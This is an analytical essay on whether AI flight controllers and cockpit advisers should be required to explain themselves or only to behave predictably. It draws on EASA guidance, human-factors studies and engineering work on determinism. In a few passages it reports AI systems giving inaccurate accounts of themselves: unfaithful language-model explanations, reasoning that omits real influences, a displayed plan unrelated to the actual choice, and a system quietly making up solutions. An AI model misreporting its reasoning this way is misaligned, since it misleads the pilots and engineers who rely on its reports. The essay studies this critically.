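For a controller that chooses in this way, the bars accurately show the final comparison. They don't show which sensor readings led the controller to rate the runway margin so poorly, and the values are the controller's estimates, which may be wrong. Developers also have to divide the reward before training, so they cannot add the method to a finished controller. Many flight controllers produce a continuous command, such as a thrust setting, without comparing the values of a few actions. Developers could train separate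 value estimates alongside such a controller, but these might not reflect what determined the command.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that comparisons of this kind may explain less as the number of parts grows. A second survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), finds that these comparisons may help lay people see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but that people need further steps before they can act on the explanation. Because the bars explain only one decision, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines them with summaries of the agent's general behavior.

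### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can put an explanation into ordinary sentences. In one arrangement, it receives the sensor readings and the controller's output and writes, "Going around because the speed and tailwind would make the landing too long." The explanation is highly plausible because a human pilot might say the same. But it is at least partly unfaithful, because the controller in the example never calculated a landing distance. The language model added that reason from its general knowledge of flying.

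A language model can also be the adviser, for example when it recommends an airport for a diversion and writes out its reasoning. If it writes the reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the recommendation and may affect it, but it can still omit something that influenced the recommendation. Engineers can look for omissions by changing something the reasoning does not mention, such as the order in which the airports are listed, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

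A fast model can write 40 words in a second or two. The pilot then needs another ten seconds to read them, at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, and more time to check them against the instruments. This delay is acceptable when the crew has several minutes to choose an airport. Reading alone would have taken more than a third of the Asiana crew's 28 seconds.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a related concern about AI systems in general. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns that a system at the limits of its operational design domain may make up a solution without telling the user.

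### EASA's objectives for explanations to operators

EASA's concept paper is the most detailed official attempt to turn these ideas into requirements. It offers guidance to companies seeking approval for an AI system. Issue 02 does not yet cover reinforcement learning, and it initially excludes machine learning from the most safety-critical functions, which would probably rule out a controller with full command of an airliner's approach.

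The amount of explanation EASA expects depends on how the system and the operator share the work. A Level 1A system, such as an improved display of nearby traffic, needs no more explanation than existing cockpit design rules require. Explanation becomes necessary at Level 1B, where the system might recommend a diversion route. It remains necessary at Level 2, where the system can choose and carry out actions while the operator oversees it and can override it. The controller in the go-around example would be at Level 2.

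Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, deal with explanations and warnings for operators:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation for each output that matters to the operator's tasks |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that let the operator judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
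| EXP-13 | Fit the level of detail to the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the operator's trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let the operator adjust the level of detail, if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available, considering time pressure, the operator's needs and the effect on the operation |
| EXP-16 | Let the operator ask for an explanation or for more detail |
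| EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Give operators procedures for responding when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its operational design domain |
| EXP-19 | Tell the operator about unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

For EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the weight it gave to each factor and any trade-off it made between operational needs, cost and risk. Feature attribution could supply the weights and reward decomposition the trade-off, once the guidance covers reinforcement learning.

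EASA's EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithful explanations, but its single sentence does not define a valid explanation or suggest how an applicant could demonstrate one. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace for testing AI agents, proposes a method. The agents show their plans in a form similar to the strips controllers use to track flights, and people assess the plans as they would a trainee's. Experienced assessors can tell whether a plan is sensible, but an agent could display a sensible plan that had little to do with how it chose its instructions. Engineers would therefore also have to check whether the agent follows the plan and whether its behaviour changes when the plan's stated reasons change.

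### Latent explainability and time-critical situations

EXP-15 and EXP-16 concern the timing of explanations, and EASA's guidance on them starts with training before the flight. Operators learn how a system works and later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. EASA calls this latent explainability and says that operators "compute their own explanation" on behalf of the system. For example, a pilot who has learned that the controller goes around when a fast approach coincides with a tailwind can explain a go-around at 800 feet without reading anything.

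The same knowledge would have let the pilot expect the go-around, so latent explainability is hard to separate from a good mental model. EASA lists anticipating the system's behaviour as one purpose of explaining it to operators, along with building trust and understanding its actions. The knowledge depends on the accuracy of the training material, however, and a pilot who has studied an inaccurate surrogate tree will confidently reach a wrong explanation.

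During the flight, EASA wants the system to inform the operator before it takes an action that will affect the operation. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice avoids startling the crew and gives them time to react. EASA considers it more important for information about short-term manoeuvres, while information about decisions with long-term effects can come during the action.

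EASA then gives four examples of explanation after an action. In one, the situation is time-critical, and EASA sees "no need or benefit for the end user" in a real-time explanation. In the others, the applicant has a reason to schedule the explanation for later, the operator asks for it, or the system provides it to update the operator's awareness and reinforce trust.

EASA presents the statement about time-critical situations as guidance, with no experiment to support it, and does not say how little time makes a situation time-critical. The statement also seems to conflict with EASA's guidance on EXP-13, which says that operators in more time-critical situations need concise explanations to understand and follow the system's actions. The two passages are compatible if the first covers situations where the operator has seconds and the second covers those where the operator has a minute or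 more, but an applicant would have to decide the boundary between them.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 draft

EASA's November 2025 proposal for binding rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller notes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that these requirements include articles on transparency and human oversight. According to Ryan, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September.

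EASA told Halldale that explanations for operators and human-centred design are key to the proposal because they help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. This emphasises the limits of a system's competence rather than the reasons for individual outputs. The proposal also bars systems from learning during operations, which helps latent explainability because what pilots learn about a controller in training stays true until the manufacturer issues an update.

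The European Cockpit Association goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. If understanding means knowing what actually produced a deep network's decision, this standard would exclude most learned controllers, because no current method can confirm that.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, the June draft, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, advanced automation (Level 3) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026 and still described it as a proposal in a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In that paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected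 role is realistic in both normal and abnormal situations.

EASA's announcements of the NPA and of Issue 03 describe their scope without mentioning the passage on time-critical situations. Issue 02 sketched what Level 3 would need. A remote operator who supervises several drones and can override them would need enough explanation or other information to decide when to override them. A fully autonomous aircraft would have no operator, so it would not need to provide operator explanations.

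## The argument that operators short of time need anticipation, not explanation

EASA's guidance sees no need to explain an action to the operator while a time-critical situation is under way, but gives no argument for this. A full argument, which would also justify requiring less explanation in general, needs four premises:

1. In an urgent event, the chance to intervene ends before the operator can read an explanation and check it.
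2. What the operator does in that time depends on what the operator already expects.
3. Explanations of the automation's outputs do little to improve those expectations.
4. Engineers can make learned automation predictable enough without making it explainable.

The conclusion is that regulators should require predictability and not explainability.

This conclusion is broader than the premises support. They concern an operator who has perhaps half a minute or less, but a rule about explainability would also affect training, slower decisions and the engineers who test the system. If all four premises are true, regulators could stop requiring explanations for operators during urgent events. Justifying the removal of other explanations would require further premises about people who are not short of time.

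### A time budget for two events

Suppose a learned controller is flying an approach and lets the speed fall. The pilot has 12 seconds before the aircraft is too low and slow to recover. On another flight, an AI adviser recommends a diversion, and the crew has ten minutes to decide and turn. The table gives invented times in seconds, assuming people read four words a second. The explanation is 20 words long in the first case and 200 in the second.

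| Step | Falling speed, with explanation | Falling speed, no explanation | Diversion, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Read | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Judge | 4 | 2 | 240 |
| Act | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 425 |
| Time available | 12 | 12 | 600 |

A pilot who reads the explanation of the falling speed and checks it against the instruments finishes four seconds too late, while one who only compares the actual speed with the expected speed has three seconds to spare.

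If *T* is the time available and *n*, *j* and *a* are the times for noticing, judging and acting, the longest explanation that fits is

*w* = 4 × (*T* − *n* − *j* − *a*) words

For the falling speed this gives 4 × (12 − 3 − 4 − 4) = 4 words. That is enough for "speed sensor reading high", from which the pilot would know to look at the other airspeed display. If the pilot could check the message in two seconds instead of four, 12 words would fit. The first premise therefore holds for a paragraph from a language model or a chart of influences, but not for a message of a few words that the pilot can check at a glance.

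Noticing a problem may take longer than reading an explanation of it. On Asiana 214, the pilots took at least 17 of the 28 seconds to notice that the speed was too low. They had also overlooked the word HOLD, so they might well have overlooked an explanation beside it.

One objection is that many cockpit decisions leave time for an explanation. In the diversion example, the crew reads 200 words, spends four minutes judging them and still has almost three minutes left. Defenders of the argument can reply that it covers only urgent events, but regulators would then have to decide which functions count as urgent. Pilots who have time to review advice may still be unwilling to. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report that pilots they interviewed rejected reviewing every AI recommendation for correctness. They also report that pilots in a diversion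 experiment decided faster only when recommendations came with continuous hints about each airport.

### How long people spend on explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people considered an AI's advice without time pressure. The 283 participants, recruited online, predicted whether each of 15 university students would finish their studies or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, then gave a final answer. Some got no explanation, while others saw the factors behind the suggestion as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

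After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people with highlighting took 1.9 times as long on the final answer as people with no explanation. People with the bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and people with the text took 4.0 times as long, although all three formats gave the same kind of information. Designers could save operators a lot of time by changing only the format.

Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In 44.8 percent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who saw the explanation did not follow the instruction. They ran this test on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on a suggestion when they already agreed with it. A pilot who has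 just been surprised by the automation has more reason to read an explanation, but usually has less time to read it.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, people took six to seven seconds on average to decide when they saw only the AI's label. That is at least half of the pilot's 12 seconds. Highlighting and written reasoning each made decisions take longer.

Spending more time reading explanations does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down considerably.

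### Experiments under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants choose medicines for imaginary aliens under time pressure by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Its one-line explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

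In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and some without. The best medicine earned 1 point, an inferior medicine earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The last two columns show how often people gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
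|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice and reason from the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice and reason after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start followed poor advice much more often, even though the reason was on the screen. They took 41 seconds on average, which was enough time to read one line, but they apparently checked less. Time pressure can therefore make an explanation less useful even when people have ample time to read it.

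No group received advice without reasons, so the experiment does not show that the reasons were useless. Advice and reasons together also helped when the timer was running, as people scored 0.74 if they had both from the start and 0.51 if they had neither.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person worked both with and without the timer, in alternating five-minute blocks. They followed poor advice 56 percent of the time with the timer and 51 percent without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. People who had worked under pressure kept their fast habits after the timer disappeared, so the researchers later used separate groups. All the participants were lay people solving unfamiliar puzzles, so they had no professional experience to draw on.

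*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers who treat serious injuries worked through 12 simulated cases based on real emergencies involving children. In each case they listened to a spoken report, which lasted 91 seconds on average, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display organised the information as it arrived. In others the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the report, a quarter of them deliberately wrong.

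The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI support. Organising the information alone produced no detectable improvement. Neither kind of support made people detectably slower.

In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. The providers had about two minutes in total. Advice can therefore come too late even when time remains, because the person may already have committed to a decision.

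It isn't clear how the recommendations helped. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared, and decisions were not detectably more accurate with correct recommendations than with incorrect ones. The display also did not explain how the system reached its recommendations, so the experiment is evidence about the timing of advice rather than about explanations.

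### Expectations and surprises

The same experiment supports the premise that people in a hurry act on what they already expect. In about half of the 816 decisions, providers gave their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, but before the findings of the hospital examination. They changed their first answer in only 11 percent of decisions. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner and stay closer to the first information they received.

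However, people can act on a wrong expectation, as the Asiana crew did. The premise describes what operators do, not whether it works. This risk is a reason to give operators accurate expectations beforehand, which is the purpose of a predictability requirement.

A harder objection is that when the automation does something unexpected, the pilot has to work out whether it is wrong or has detected something the pilot missed. Suppose a learned controller pushes the nose down at low altitude. The pilot should allow this if the wing is about to stall, but should override it at once if a faulty sensor is falsely indicating a stall. Even a pilot who knows that the controller lowers the nose when it detects a stall can't choose between these responses without knowing whether the stall is real.

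A defender of the argument can reply that pilots often have a response that is safe whatever the cause. When the speed is falling on approach, they can add thrust and climb away, then look for the reason at a safe height. This does not work for the lowered nose, where the two possible causes call for opposite actions. Then the pilot needs a short message and sensor readings to compare, such as "stall detected" beside the values from both sensors. Better predictability would make surprises rarer, but it would not provide this information when one occurs.

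### Endsley's distinction between transparency and explainability

Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness appear throughout this research, separates the information operators need during operation from the information they need for learning. In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, she describes useful transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective" and directed at building mental models. Transparency in her sense includes a preview of what the system will do next, but the display also shows what the system has perceived, how it interprets this, what it is doing, its goals and how well it can handle the situation.

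Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) applies the distinction to decisions made under time pressure. People who must decide in real time often can't study complex explanations, and a system that offers one for every action may overload them. Transparency through the display is more likely to help. Endsley nevertheless says that AI systems must have explainability features, because people need them to learn what a system can and cannot do. She would probably accept the premise that operators often lack time to read explanations, but not the conclusion that regulators should require only predictability.

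A committee of the US National Academies took a similar position in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), its report on military teams of people and AI. The committee's opinion, which it does not present as an experimental result, is that explanations in fast-moving situations mainly improve mental models for later use, while decisions at the time depend mainly on the display. It adds that both may affect decisions directly when there is enough time.

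The committee also reports that researchers disagree about how much the display itself can help operators. Some expect operators' mental models of learning systems to go out of date, so they want more information in real time. Others think people in demanding military work are too busy to review it and should get it in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards. The committee calls for research into what information operators need at each stage. In flight automation, EASA's proposed ban on learning during operations would weaken the case for more real-time information.

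Some evidence favours giving brief reasons during operation. A National Academies committee describes an experiment in which Mercado and colleagues (2016) varied how much information an AI agent's display showed. When they added the agent's reasoning to basic information about what it was doing, people correctly used its advice 11 percent more and correctly rejected it 12 percent more. Adding information about uncertainty improved correct use by another 2 percent and correct rejection by another 14 percent. The committee found mixed results on workload across such studies, and says researchers still need to establish which types of information are worth showing under different time demands.

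These findings don't fit a simple choice between prediction and explanation. A display might show that the aircraft will turn left in ten seconds, that it has detected traffic ahead, and that it is unsure of the traffic's height. The first is a preview, the second is a short reason, and the third helps the pilot decide how far to trust the other two. A requirement for predictability alone could leave out the second and third.

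### Whether explanations improve forecasts

Some evidence supports the claim that explanations do little to improve people's expectations of a system. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, different displays of a classifier's rule changed how predictable people found the classifier but not how well they predicted it. Endsley also cites research by Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people tend to form very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and resist correcting them.

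Other experiments contradict this argument. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, built a surrogate decision tree for an agent and had a language model describe the branch that applied to the current situation. People in their study predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them about as helpful for this as ones written by a human expert.

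In one of their examples, an engineer agent in a simulated search and rescue task is moving east. Its policy may be to clear rubble as soon as it finds any, or to explore every room first. Both policies produce the same move, so watching it doesn't help an observer predict the next one. If an explanation of the move mentions only unexplored rooms, the observer can infer that the agent will probably pass the rubble and keep exploring.

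*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested whether people could apply an explanation to a new situation. For one type of question, participants saw a map on which a group of agents had failed a task, with an explanation of which conditions were missing. They then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with those from an older method, and the extra information did not slow them down. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how people would have done with none. For another type of question, the explanation described which tasks could come next, so it was close to a preview.

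The premise is therefore too general. Explanations that only rank the influences on one output may barely improve forecasts, while those that reveal a strategy or the conditions for an action can help a lot. The agents in these experiments did simple tasks in small simulated worlds, and their behaviour may have been easier to summarise in a few conditions than an aircraft's behaviour in gusty wind. Zhang and colleagues also found that lay people struggled to spot invented facts in explanations, so a false explanation could make their forecasts worse.

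The most practical use of these results is in training, where EASA's latent explainability begins. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) found a related benefit with automated cars. People's trust fell temporarily after the car malfunctioned or handed control back to them, unless they had received information about the system before the drive. However, steady trust does not prove that drivers could predict the next malfunction.

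Someone who wants to require only predictability can accept all of this. On that view, explanations in training are one way to improve pilots' forecasts, and regulators should test the forecasts and let manufacturers choose how to make them accurate. A manufacturer whose pilots predict the controller well after ten hours of simulator practice would not have to explain how it works. But if pilots can reach the required accuracy only after learning the controller's strategy from an explanation, manufacturers will in practice have to provide one, even if the rule doesn't mention it.

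### Predictable without being explainable

The last premise depends on what engineers can build, and on how anyone would know that a controller is predictable enough. Pilots could forecast the controller's behaviour on many approaches and then watch it fly them. If each approach independently has probability *p* of surprising them, the probability of no surprises in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 300 and *p* = 0.01, this is about 5 percent. After 300 approaches without a surprise, they could be fairly confident that surprises occur on fewer than about one approach in 100. Showing with the same confidence that surprises occur on fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches. A simulator could fly that many, but pilots could hardly forecast them all.

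The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The controller described earlier went around because of a cloud's shadow on the runway. If nearly all its trials took place under clear or fully overcast skies, pilots might predict it almost perfectly and still be surprised on a partly cloudy day. A faithful explanation of one go-around could have shown engineers the problem, and they could then have added partly cloudy days to the tests or retrained the controller. So even if pilots never see an explanation, engineers may need one to show that pilots' predictions will hold in new conditions. Without one, they have to test more widely or restrict the controller to conditions close to those they have tested.

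A controller can also behave predictably but wrongly. Suppose a controller always flares (raises the nose before touchdown) too late, and pilots learn to expect this and take over at 100 feet. A defender of the argument can fairly say that this is safer than an occasional late flare that nobody expects, and that separate performance standards should keep such a controller out of service. But engineers need to know the cause of the fault to correct it. If they just retrain the controller until the late flares stop, it may develop a different error that pilots have not learned to expect.

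## Whether fixed weights and determinism make a system predictable

Pilots can rely on what they learned about a controller in training only if it behaves the same way in flight. Manufacturers can make this more likely by fixing the weights before approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, divides AI into "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and implementations that keep learning in operation. Fixed and deterministic are different properties, and a controller with both can still surprise its pilot.

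### Four separate properties

A controller has fixed weights if its internal numbers stay the same after approval. Under EASA's definition, it is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. It has low sensitivity if a small change in its inputs changes its output only slightly. Unlike these three properties, predictability depends on who is observing the controller, and EASA notes that a lack of information or excessive complexity can limit it.

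A controller with fixed weights may give equal probabilities to passing a storm on the left and on the right, then draw a random number to choose, so the same inputs can lead to opposite turns. A controller that keeps learning in flight can be deterministic. If its learning rule has no random part, two aircraft with the same history will end up with the same weights. Randomness can also be harmless. A pilot who needs to know the pitch to within one degree can ignore a random variation of up to 0.1 degrees in each pitch command.

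A trained network with fixed weights only does arithmetic, so it is deterministic unless its developers add randomness or the computer does the arithmetic inconsistently. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European committee that writes standards for AI in aircraft, nevertheless attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, because a model responds consistently to similar inputs. They acknowledge, however, that models can be sensitive to variations in their inputs, and their claim is true only of models with low sensitivity.

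### A deterministic rule that defeats forecasting

A short formula shows that determinism does not guarantee predictability. Each step replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the result becomes the *x* for the next step. The table shows the results from starting values of 0.3 and 0.300001.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
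| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The formula never changes and has no random part, but someone who knows it perfectly and knows the starting value to within a millionth still can't forecast step 20. By then, starting values that close together lead to unrelated results. The gap between them doubles on average with each step, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Explaining the formula wouldn't help, because the forecaster already understands it completely.

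Mathematicians call this behaviour chaotic. A well-designed flight controller usually does the opposite, because it corrects deviations. If two approaches start 2 knots apart in speed and the controller reduces the gap by 20 percent each second, the gap after ten seconds is 2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.2 knots. A pilot who misjudged the starting speed by 2 knots could still predict the later speed well. Both the formula and this controller are deterministic, but the controller is more predictable because it shrinks small gaps instead of amplifying them.

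### Bounds on sensitivity

Engineers can limit sensitivity with a Lipschitz bound. A function *f* has a Lipschitz bound *L* if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *x′*|

Suppose a controller sets the aircraft's pitch from its airspeed, and its command can change by at most *L* = 0.2 degrees per knot. If it commands 3 degrees nose-up at 140 knots, it must command between 2 and 4 degrees nose-up at 145 knots. An airspeed sensor that reads 2 knots too high can change the command by at most 0.4 degrees. With *L* = 10, the same error could change the command by up to 20 degrees, so the bound would be almost useless to the pilot.

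A bound also makes testing more informative. If engineers test this controller every 2 knots, every speed is within 1 knot of a tested one, so every command is within 0.2 degrees of one they have checked. Without a bound, the tests would not limit what the controller could command between tested speeds.

Engineers can calculate an upper bound on how much a neural network enlarges a difference between two inputs by multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer can enlarge it. Three layers with maximum factors of 2, 3 and 1.5 give a bound of 9. The network's true sensitivity may be much lower, because the layers rarely all enlarge the same difference by their maximum. For a controller with many inputs, engineers also have to put the inputs on a common scale, for example by deciding how many knots of airspeed count as much as one degree of bank.

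A bound on the controller alone does not limit what happens over a whole flight. The chaotic formula has a Lipschitz bound of 4, so one step can turn a gap of one millionth into at most four millionths. Over 20 steps, the limit grows to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times the original gap. A controller that issues 50 commands a second issues 9,000 in a three-minute approach. Engineers therefore have to study the controller and the aircraft together to learn whether small differences grow.

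A bound can't remove sudden changes from yes-or-no decisions either. The controller in the earlier go-around example abandons the landing when its score passes 0.5. Even if the score rises gradually with speed, a score of 0.499 leads to a landing and 0.501 to a climb. Designers can keep the controller from switching back and forth, but every such decision still has a boundary.

Sensitivity is one of six characteristics of trained models that the FAA has described to industry, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Others include expected error and the completeness of the data. The agency expects manufacturers to set requirements for each system based on these characteristics and to show that the deployed system meets them.

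### What breaks determinism in practice

Some controllers seem inconsistent because they have a memory that the pilot can't see. Suppose a controller keeps a running estimate of the wind over the past 30 seconds. On two approaches, the instruments may show the same speed, height and position, but the controller may command different thrust because the aircraft has just flown through a gust on one of them. An engineer who can read the memory would find the controller deterministic, but the pilot sees it respond differently to what looks like the same situation.

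Sensor noise has a similar effect. An airspeed sensor may read 140.1 knots on one approach and 139.8 on the next when the true speed is 140 both times. The controller therefore never receives quite the same inputs twice, and its sensitivity to these small differences determines how much its outputs vary.

Timing can vary too. If a camera image takes slightly too long to process, the controller may have to use the previous one. At 50 images a second and an approach speed of 137 knots, the aircraft moves about 1.4 metres between images. Replaying the recorded images won't reproduce the flight exactly unless the recording also shows when the controller used each one.

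The least visible cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide long sums among many small units. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single GPU typically gives the same result on every run, but different GPU designs may add the numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes this software cause from differences in the circuits, which can also round differently.

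Shared computers add another source of variation. When a server runs a language model for many users, the order in which it adds numbers often depends on how many requests it is handling, as *DiFR* (2025) describes. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that processing requests in groups can change outputs even when the GPU program and random seed stay the same. The differences followed a pattern and were not purely random.

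Rounding might change a flight controller's pitch command by a hundred-thousandth of a degree, which no pilot would notice. It could matter when a go-around score is almost exactly 0.5, but a pilot could not have predicted that decision anyway. Language models make such close decisions more often because they choose each word from many candidates. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a tiny numerical difference can change the choice when the leading candidates are nearly tied, and the rest of the text then builds on a different word. Two crews who give a shared language model the same weather and fuel data might therefore get different advice about where to divert.

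Engineers can remove much of this variation. DiFR reports that GPU programs whose results do not depend on the number of requests give identical outputs if the model, software and device stay the same. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) removes the variation on ARM processors, which are common in small devices, by using eight-bit whole numbers. This works because whole numbers add up exactly in any order. Storing more digits reduces the differences but does not guarantee identical results.

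Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires the computer on the aircraft to remain consistent with the one the manufacturer validated. A manufacturer that changes the computer has to work out which parts of the approval evidence to recheck. This control matters most to engineers, who need determinism to reproduce a fault, and to investigators who replay a recorded flight through the model.

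### What regulators require in 2026

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A manufacturer has to establish the safety of a learned system before use and again for every new version, which limits how often it can issue updates. Nobody can approve each version of a learning system separately, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA considers this a research topic and says it may require new regulations.

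The roadmap is a strategy and has no legal force. It tells regulators to treat problems in how people interact with automation as ordinary human-factors issues unless AI adds new risks. So a manufacturer that fixes a controller's weights must still meet the existing requirement for behaviour that is "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze at approval, as does its November 2025 proposal. EASA told Halldale that manufacturers may update a model only through controlled and documented changes, and that monitoring in service should detect any decline in performance. EASA's June 2026 draft adds reinforcement learning, but this need not conflict with the earlier position, because a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly with fixed weights.

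British military guidance is similar. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain. It warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges". It suggests that designers surround the AI with traditionally built monitors that can limit what the whole system does even if the model behaves strangely.

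The Military Aviation Authority says that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible even for a fixed model, as it is for complex conventional software. A controller with ten inputs, each with 100 possible levels, has 10²⁰ combinations. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about three million years. The authority also says that testing cannot replace careful development.

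Industry does not yet have a finished standard for that development. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, are preparing one jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. It also plans to publish a separate analysis of reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

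Aviation rates software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. It would therefore not cover a controller whose failure could destroy an airliner. They also report the FAA's concern that the standard emphasizes the development process more than the finished model. A manufacturer could follow a careful process and still produce a controller that pilots can't predict.

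Regulators have made some progress on individual systems. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

### Pilots flying with controllers that adapt

In the 2000s, NASA tested a controller that changed during flight, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network compared the aircraft's actual response to the pilot's stick with the response given by a reference model, a set of equations for how the aircraft should respond. The network kept adjusting its weights to reduce the difference. NASA wanted pilots to be able to keep control after damage or a failure, and changing the weights helped keep the aircraft's response familiar.

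*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes some of these flights. The system simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, and pilots flew in formation with and without adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll, pilots encountered a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's motion and make each swing larger.

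In *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting* (2013), NASA researchers Anna Trujillo and Irene Gregory found that an adaptive controller helped pilots most when it took three seconds to adapt. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* (Trujillo, Gregory and Hempley, 2014) reports a later experiment that simulated failures of control surfaces. When the controller took longer to adapt, pitch and roll errors grew and pilots moved the stick more. The researchers concluded that a controller should adapt as fast as possible, because the pilot is adapting at the same time.

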